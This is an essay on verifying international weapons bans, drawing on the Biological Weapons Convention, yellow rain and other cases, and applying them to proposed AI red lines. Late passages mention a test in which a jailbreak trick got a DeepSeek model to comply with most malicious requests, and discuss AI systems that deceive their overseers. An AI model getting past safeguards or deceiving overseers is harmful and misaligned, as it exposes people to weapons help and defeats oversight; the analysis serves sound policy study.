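The lack of checks may have done more harm in Moscow than in Washington. Soviet officials were convinced that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons. After the Cold War, some former scientists from the Soviet program told researchers that intelligence officers had encouraged this belief. The officers reasoned that a treaty without verification would be pointless unless the Americans meant to cheat.

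Bayes's rule shows how hard it was for an honest United States to correct them. Suppose a Soviet official thought there was a 20 percent chance that the Americans were complying. With the same signing rates as before, an American signature should have raised that estimate only to 21 percent. If the Americans had instead passed an inspection that clears nearly every complier but only three in ten violators, the estimate should have risen to 44 percent. So besides creating false assurance, an unverifiable ban leaves a suspicious government suspicious, whatever its rival has done.

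However, American disinformation also contributed to Soviet suspicion, along with the lack of inspectors. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army gave the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Leitenberg calls this an "incomprehensibly foolish initiative". The White House and the CIA learned of it only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

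Historians don't know how much the messages mattered. In their book on the Soviet program, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that a false belief about American work may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But the Soviet leadership documents that researchers obtained in 2006 never mention the American messages. The omission is only weak evidence that the messages didn't matter, because the documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the crucial decision. The program's managers also had careers and budgets to protect, which gave them reason to believe, or at least claim to believe, the worst about the Americans.

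It isn't clear that inspections would have persuaded Soviet officials. As far as Leitenberg can tell, Soviet intelligence never found an American weapons site after 1971, and two decades of finding nothing did not lead Soviet leaders to end their own program. Officials who could explain away that lack of evidence might have explained away a clean inspection report too. Still, an inspection would have given anyone in the Soviet government who doubted that such sites existed some evidence to cite.

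### The failed verification protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991 drew attention to Iraq's germ weapons, the BWC's members tried to add the missing checks. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) describe the attempt in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. An expert group evaluated 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that some combination of them would help. A second group held 24 sessions from 1995 to 2001 to draft a protocol, or additional agreement. Its last working text contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text, but the United States rejected it and the negotiations collapsed.

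The American government said the protocol would not work. Wasil and colleagues quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, who objected that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The government also wanted to protect secrets about its defenses against germ weapons, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal their trade secrets.

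Mahley's objection is also about false assurance, but it concerns weak inspections rather than a treaty with none. Suppose people think only three cheats in ten could pass an inspection, when eight in ten could. A clean report would raise their estimate of compliance from 0.5 to 0.76, when it should raise it only to 0.54. A poor inspection may mislead people more easily than an unchecked promise because it looks like evidence.

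The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) may have made a better treaty harder to get. Because germ weapons were already illegal, the United States could walk away from the verification protocol in 2001 without seeming to tolerate them. But the superpowers would not have agreed to inspections in 1972, so the weak treaty did not displace a stronger one then. The American objections of 2001 would also have applied to an entirely new treaty. And members launched the effort to add a protocol at one of the BWC's regular review conferences, which would not have existed without the treaty.

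Revill and colleagues add another reason not to blame the original treaty. Two of them took part in the talks and recall that the negotiators were still some way from a strong agreement when the United States pulled out. Other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification". Revill and colleagues doubt that the compromise text would have increased confidence much, and they think too many governments treat a protocol as an article of faith. They would prefer a new review of the available technology, clearer procedures for raising concerns, and a larger support staff than the three people the convention then had. If they are right, holding out for a strong rule can also delay modest improvements.

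### Why the gas ban gained inspectors

The 1925 ban on gas also began without inspections and gained them through the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A member can now ask for a surprise inspection of another member, which can't refuse, and inspectors can set out on as little as 12 hours' notice. Wasil and colleagues note that stopping the inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the treaty organization's executive council. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, though inspectors carried out thousands of routine visits.

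The end of the Cold War and the defeat of Iraq gave both bans the same political opening, so politics alone can't explain why only one gained inspectors. Revill and colleagues cite two other differences. Nikita Smidovich, a former United Nations weapons inspector, thinks the chemical industry accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over its role in making gas. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted intrusive visits. The second difference is that inspectors can check a chemical plant's records against the quantities on site, but this works poorly for living organisms. A small sample can grow into a large stock, so measuring the amount present on one day reveals little.

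Inspections of biological sites can sometimes work, though. After 1991, United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit to a germ weapons program that it had hidden among ordinary laboratories and factories. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors had far more access than a great power would voluntarily give them.

Limits on AI behavior look more like limits on biological weapons than on chemical ones, because a model can be copied in hours, the same computers can serve permitted and forbidden purposes, and developers have valuable trade secrets. An unverifiable ban can be a first step toward a verifiable one, as it was for chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention is probably a better guide to how long the next step might take for AI.

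A simple calculation shows how much displacement would make a weak rule worse than waiting. Suppose a strong, verified agreement is worth 10 and a weak one 1, and that without the weak rule there is a 30 percent chance of getting the strong one. Waiting is then worth 3. If governments adopt the weak rule first and their chance of getting the strong one becomes *s*, the expected value is 10*s* + (1 − *s*), or 9*s* + 1. This is higher than 3 as long as *s* stays above about 22 percent, so the weak rule is worth having unless it removes more than about a quarter of the original chance. If it raises that chance, as supporters expect, adopting it is clearly better than waiting. Nobody has a good estimate of *s*, and two treaties are too few to provide one.

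### What companies did with voluntary promises

AI companies have already made many promises that nobody can enforce. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was a little above half overall and 17 percent for protecting weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

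All sixteen companies had accepted the same commitments, so their acceptance didn't indicate which would score well. This is close to the case in which compliers and violators are almost equally likely to sign. But a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because the scores mostly show how little an outsider could confirm. A company might guard its weights carefully without disclosing how, or guard them badly while publishing impressive reports.

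The commitments still did some good because they gave the researchers an agreed list to score against. A government red line could give journalists and scholars a similar list, but it would be harder to use because armed forces publish far less about their safety work than companies do.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. They said they would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and what they would do if a model reached them. By March 2025, twenty companies had signed and twelve had published a policy, according to the evaluation group METR. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep its promise by setting them so high that its models would never reach them.

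### Is the Global Call too vague to mean anything?

Signatories can also overestimate how much they agree with one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that builds online forums for the AI safety community, made this complaint, among others, about the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* soon after its launch in September 2025. He had read the text looking for an actual red line and found none. Without one, he thought, the Call was hardly different from an appeal for good AI governance, which almost anyone would support.

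Habryka also objected to the examples that the organizers listed separately. In his view, a red line needs an identifiable threshold, and crossing it should lead to drastic action. He thought almost none of the examples qualified. For comparison, he invented three bad red lines: against AI that threatens the jobs of a large part of the population, AI that communicates inaccurate information, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He could not see how the organizers' examples differed in kind from these. He expected confusion and conflict later, when people found that they had signed up to very different things.

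Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped lead the campaign, replied that the text was broad on purpose. He thought naming a specific line would probably have ended the project. Even the core team had been unsure about the wording, and he believed some versions would have done more harm than good. He said negotiators and scientists could work out the details later. He also pointed out that the Call asks for international prohibitions with enforcement, which is more than asking companies to run tests.

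Ségerie argued that an arbitrary threshold can work. Safety rules for nuclear power and aviation set a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower, but having a threshold is useful. A technical body could set thresholds for AI in the same way and update them as the science improves.

His comparison, like the earlier analogy with nuclear licensing, works better inside one country than between rivals. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance that an AI system will deceive its overseers, and a rival government would have no reason to accept another's figure. Ségerie admitted that the negotiations could be painful.

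Habryka seems right that the Call's text settles very little, but that matters less for a petition than it would for a treaty. The danger is that governments will copy the broad language and leave out the verification. The organizers want both. When a reader objected that they were citing the BWC as a success, they answered that the Call insists on verification because the BWC lacks it. A summit could still adopt a sentence against "unacceptable" AI systems, and each government could leave believing that the others had accepted its own interpretation.

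### The case for waiting

Wasil and colleagues draw the strictest lesson from the BWC. After comparing it with the systems for nuclear safeguards, American and Russian nuclear arms, chemical weapons and arms exports, they concluded that verification is essential. They think the Soviet violation stayed secret for so long because the treaty lacked checks and relied on states to report on themselves, and they expect an international AI agreement to need verification as a foundation.

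The cases cited for this conclusion are more mixed than it suggests. Iran was subject to nuclear inspections, but an exiled opposition group exposed its secret program in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed the violations, and the United Nations imposed sanctions. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it accepted inspections. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022, but both countries said the next year that they would keep to the treaty's limits. Inspections clearly help, especially by turning an outsider's tip into a finding that other governments can act on. But the comparison can't show that an uninspected rule is worse than no rule, because it includes no case in which states had no rule.

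James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, goes further and calls the demand for international AI agreements premature. He argues that nuclear arms control became possible because Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks an AI agreement would need a similar shared fear and a shared wish to act on it, and he saw neither in Beijing or Moscow. He also warns that China might negotiate to slow American progress. In earlier talks on conventional weapons, he says, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

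Lewis describes two possible agreements on AI and biological weapons. Leaders could make a general political promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, or they could agree on specific performance thresholds, like those for range and payload in an existing arrangement on missile exports. He thinks people don't yet understand AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. He suspects that blanket bans are popular because they let people skip the hard work of identifying the risk.

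Part of Lewis's case is out of date. After he wrote, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, so Beijing is at least willing to talk. But the dialogue hasn't yet produced a prohibition, and his point about thresholds still holds. His warning about one-sided limits also deserves attention. An unverifiable rule could be lopsided in practice even if its wording is fair, because a country with a free press and independent courts is more likely to expose its own violations.

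Lewis's argument is weaker against a bare declaration than against a treaty. He says that leaders are unlikely to make a general promise, and he mentions the difficulty of verification as a further obstacle. He doesn't argue that the promise would do harm or create false assurance. For now, he would rather amend the existing agreements on weapons of mass destruction. For AI and germ weapons, that would mean amending the BWC, which still has no inspectors.

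## Does an unverifiable ban invite accusations that cannot be settled?

Wrongly suspecting a country of breaking a ban can do as much harm as wrongly trusting it to comply. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria may worry a neighboring country at any time, but once both countries have banned biological weapons, the neighbor may also suspect a violation. If nobody has a trusted way to check, the accuser can't prove the charge and an innocent government can't clear itself. Critics of unverifiable bans expect such disputes to damage relations between rivals and discredit the ban.

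### How often an accusation would be right

Suppose a country runs 100 dual-use projects, and 5 of them break a ban. A rival's intelligence agency flags 80 percent of the violators and 10 percent of the innocent projects. That is 4 violators and 9 or 10 innocent projects, so only about 30 percent of the flagged projects broke the ban. The agency judges about nine projects in ten correctly, but most of its accusations are false because innocent projects are so much more common.

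Better detection barely helps, because even if the agency caught all 5 violators, the share of the accused who are guilty would rise only to 34 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent instead would raise it to 68 percent, but that is hard with a dual-use technology. A second agency's agreement may add little evidence, because both agencies may be misreading the same building.

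Inspectors could help far more. Suppose they visit every flagged project, wrongly clear one violator in five and wrongly condemn one innocent project in twenty. About 87 percent of the projects they condemn would have broken the ban. Without inspectors, even an honest government running ten innocent projects would have a 65 percent chance of facing an accusation because its rival flagged at least one of them. In the repeated game described earlier, a single false alarm could end both sides' restraint.

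### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia for use against rebels. If he was right, the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) sets out both sides of the dispute that followed. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, described aircraft releasing an oily yellow liquid, after which people vomited, bled and sometimes died. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported fungal toxins on leaves from Cambodia, and later in blood and urine from alleged victims. American officials said they also had secret evidence but refused to release it.

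In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at some of the yellow material under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. American officials then suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the toxins into people's lungs. One analyst called it "a very clever, clever mixture". When the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and a colleague described the yellow spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale bee expert, he thought they were bee droppings. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes a 1984 trip to Thailand on which Meselson, Seeley and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots.

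The two sides also disagreed about the chemistry. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no fungal toxins. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by an American military analyst, who found that the Minnesota laboratory had reported toxins in 24 of the 146 people in its comparison group, or 16 percent. The laboratory's published rate for alleged victims was much higher, at nearly 40 percent, but the analyst concluded that the blood and urine tests were not evidence of an attack.

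Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the government laboratories tested for them. Meselson and Robinson answer that rapid breakdown would also undermine the positive results. In monkeys, a blood test could detect this kind of poisoning for only about six hours, but the refugees gave their samples weeks after the alleged attacks.

The United Nations sent experts, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let them in. In December 1982 the experts reported that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence either. NTI, an American nonproliferation group, concludes that investigators need to arrive while the evidence is fresh and have full access to the sites and the victims. A team from the US State and Defense Departments later spent three years in Thailand checking the refugees' stories, and some refugees retracted theirs.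 In 1985 the team judged the information about the Hmong "too incomplete or implausible" to support any conclusion. The US government did not publicly acknowledge this finding or withdraw the charge.

Twenty years after Haig's speech, Tucker still considered it a mystery whether anyone had used toxins in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and Robinson think the evidence points to nothing worse than riot-control agents such as tear gas. Bees explain the spots very well, but nobody can prove that no chemical attack took place in Laos. Meselson's record shows how hard these judgments are. He was probably right about yellow rain, but in the same years he found the Soviet cover story for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths plausible.

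### Two complaints under the BWC

Article V of the BWC obliges members to consult one another about problems, and later conferences added a right to call a formal meeting of all members. UN Geneva counts only two such meetings, in 1997 and 2022. Article VI also lets a member complain to the UN Security Council.

Cuba called the first meeting. It accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, from a fumigation plane that crossed the island in October 1996. The American government said the pilot had released only smoke, to show another plane where he was. Each side had half an hour to argue its case. According to a Voice of America report posted by FAS, an American scientists' group, the chairman, Ian Soutar, said it was clear that the plane had crossed Cuba and that insects had infested part of the country. But he said the meeting could not establish a causal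 link.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments thought they had left matters unresolved, while others thought that holding the meeting was enough to fulfil the duty to consult. Soutar then collected written comments. In December he told members that he could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

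Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, doubts that more time would have helped. The members could reach a finding only by consensus, so both Cuba and the United States would have had to accept it. Cuba asked for an investigation, but the United States opposed one. Zanders adds that the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to find out where the insects came from.

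Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after invading Ukraine. It claimed that Ukraine and the United States were doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories had received American money through a program that began in 1991 to secure weapons left over from the Soviet Union. Russia said it had captured secret documents, although many of them had been on public websites for years. Ukrainian scientists had followed World Health Organization advice to destroy dangerous germs in case the fighting released them, and Russia presented this as a cover-up.

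The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 member states as participants and records that they reached no consensus. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon allegations* that 42 states, besides the accused United States and Ukraine, rejected Russia's charges. Eight, including China, thought Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, but only Russia alleged a violation.

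Russia then made the first complaint under the treaty's Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would have had about four weeks to report. The Council rejected the proposal on November 2, with two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022). Mexico abstained, and its delegate said Russia had not supplied the evidence a complaint requires. India and Brazil also abstained, and both called for a binding agreement on verification.

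Most of the governments that took a position had therefore rejected the charge without any inspectors, which counts against the claim that nobody can settle accusations under an unverifiable ban. But Russia did not have to accept their judgment. UN officials told the Council that they knew of no germ weapons program in Ukraine and had no mandate or resources to investigate. Russia replied that the officials were relying on Ukraine's own declarations. The accusation also damaged the treaty, because Russia later blocked any mention of the affair in the final document of the BWC's review conference, so the members completed no formal review of how the treaty was working.

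### The factory in Khartoum

On August 20, 1998, the United States deliberately destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles, in retaliation for terrorist bombings of two American embassies in Africa. The Clinton administration said the factory had produced VX, a chemical weapon, for Osama bin Laden's organization. In the CEPA article discussed earlier, James Lewis wrongly writes that the United States suspected the factory of making biological weapons and bombed it inadvertently.

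Officials publicly described only one piece of evidence, a soil sample secretly collected near the factory. It contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Tucker points out that no neutral laboratory had confirmed the result and that nobody had taken control samples to rule out another source, such as a pesticide. Nobody had verified who had handled the sample, either. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request.

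The strike shows what can happen when a government treats a suspicion as proof, though it is hard to blame on a treaty, because Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Americans were worried about terrorists. With the base rates in the earlier example, a government that bombed every flagged project would hit more than two innocent projects for each guilty one.

### How much evidence is enough?

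Tucker suggests matching the standard of proof to the response. If a government only wants to express concern or press for an inspection, it may be enough that a violation is more likely than not. If it wants other countries to impose sanctions, the evidence should come close to what a criminal court would require. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the yellow rain charge by arguing that "the world is not a courtroom". He thought waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk.

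A flagged project in the base-rate example has a 30 percent chance of being guilty, which meets neither of Tucker's standards. A government that feared a germ attack might still find that risk intolerable. So two governments could accept the same figures but disagree about whether to act.

Verification doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. *The Politics of Verification*, by Gallagher, examines American negotiations over nuclear test bans from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's, and Daley draws on it to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Scientists can measure how often an instrument misses a test or raises a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, while the American government wanted seven, and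 neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit uncertainty about cheating even when checks exist. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and insisted that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a country caught trying it. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, charges that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and delayed progress toward a ban.

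A verified AI agreement would face accusations too. But if opponents could exploit gaps in the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, they could make accusations far more easily if nobody could check compliance at all.

### What could one government accuse another of?

Governments already publish unflattering findings about rivals' AI models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other laboratories can run similar tests. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous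 and shortsighted", and a Chinese official could fairly object that the Commerce Department had a stake in the result. The figures also don't prove a breach of the Beijing scientists' red line on weapons, because a model can comply with a malicious request without substantially increasing anyone's ability to build a weapon.

Two months later Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model Claude in cyberattacks on about thirty organizations. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to check the claim. The accusation came from a company and concerned people's use of AI, but a government making an accusation would face the same choice between protecting its sources and convincing others.

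If governments had agreed to the Beijing lines on weapons and deception, accusations might look like this:

| Accusation | Best likely evidence | How the accused could answer |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model helps people design weapons | Transcripts that others can reproduce with the same weights | Argue that the help adds little to public knowledge |
| A commercial chatbot does | Transcripts from the accuser's own accounts | Call them forged, or share the company's logs |
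| A secret government model does | Intelligence that the accuser is reluctant to reveal | Deny it, or show inspectors a different model |
| A model deceives its overseers | Leaked messages or records of an incident | Say that the overseers knew what it was doing |

Accusations about the downloadable model are the easiest to settle, since both sides can test the same model. The hardest case is an accusation that a system deceives its own engineers. A leaked message in which they discussed the deception would be strong evidence, but it could exist only if they had detected it. Even an innocent government that opened every laboratory to inspectors could not show that its systems were honest, because its own engineers could not be sure.

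A company might look guilty even when it responds sensibly. If it learns that its model is giving dangerous help, it should fix the model at once, but investigators then can't reproduce the behavior in the current version. Ukraine's scientists had a similar problem when they destroyed their germs. The company could keep a sealed copy of the old model, but that would help only if the accuser trusted whoever held it.

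### Would the accusations come anyway?

Supporters of red lines can reply that rivals accuse each other with or without a ban. In 1952, twenty years before the BWC, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea. Zanders traces Russia's campaign against American-funded laboratories to Georgia in 2008, and by 2022 Russia also needed to justify its invasion of Ukraine. Formal complaints have been rare, with two consultative meetings and one appeal to the Security Council in the BWC's first fifty years. A ban gives accusers a legal charge and a forum, but in these cases they had political motives that didn't depend on a ban.

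A shared rule can also provide a procedure for investigating accusations. After the chemical attacks of the Iran-Iraq war, the General Assembly and the Security Council approved a mechanism that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. A member state can request an investigation without winning a vote in the Council. A team working under this mechanism confirmed the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus. The mechanism covers only the use of these weapons, not their development, and Zanders notes that it had no role in 2022 because Russia did not allege that such weapons had been used. Investigators also need a country's permission to enter.

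A similar mechanism for AI would probably work better after an incident than against a secret program. Governments could avoid some of the mistakes of the yellow rain affair by agreeing on methods in advance. Meselson and his colleagues wanted investigators to keep samples secure, divide them between independent laboratories and test proper controls. For an AI model, investigators could preserve an exact copy and have two laboratories run the same prompts on it. They could also run those prompts on other countries' models as a control. If the accuser's models gave the same answers just as often, the charge would look much weaker.

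The accused must not be able to block the finding, though, and the BWC's procedures don't prevent this. Revill and colleagues want BWC members to spell out how they would refer a complaint to the Security Council and investigate it. Zanders reports that an early draft of the treaty came with a proposed Council resolution that would have ruled out vetoes of action on a complaint, but the negotiators dropped it. The United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council would be a poor place to bring an AI complaint against either.

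Fear of exposure might still deter violations if honest governments are accused much less often than those that cheat. In the base-rate example, breaking the ban raises a project's chance of being flagged from 10 to 80 percent, a difference of 70 percentage points. If the agency flagged half of the innocent projects, the difference would be only 30 points. If a hostile rival accused everyone, obeying the ban would not lower a government's chance of being accused.

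It is hard to tell from the record whether accusations have deterred anyone. In late 1983 Reagan administration officials said that reports of lethal yellow rain attacks had fallen sharply that year, and they credited American political pressure. Meselson and his colleagues replied that the reports would also have fallen if there had been no attacks and American interviewers had accepted refugees' stories uncritically at first.
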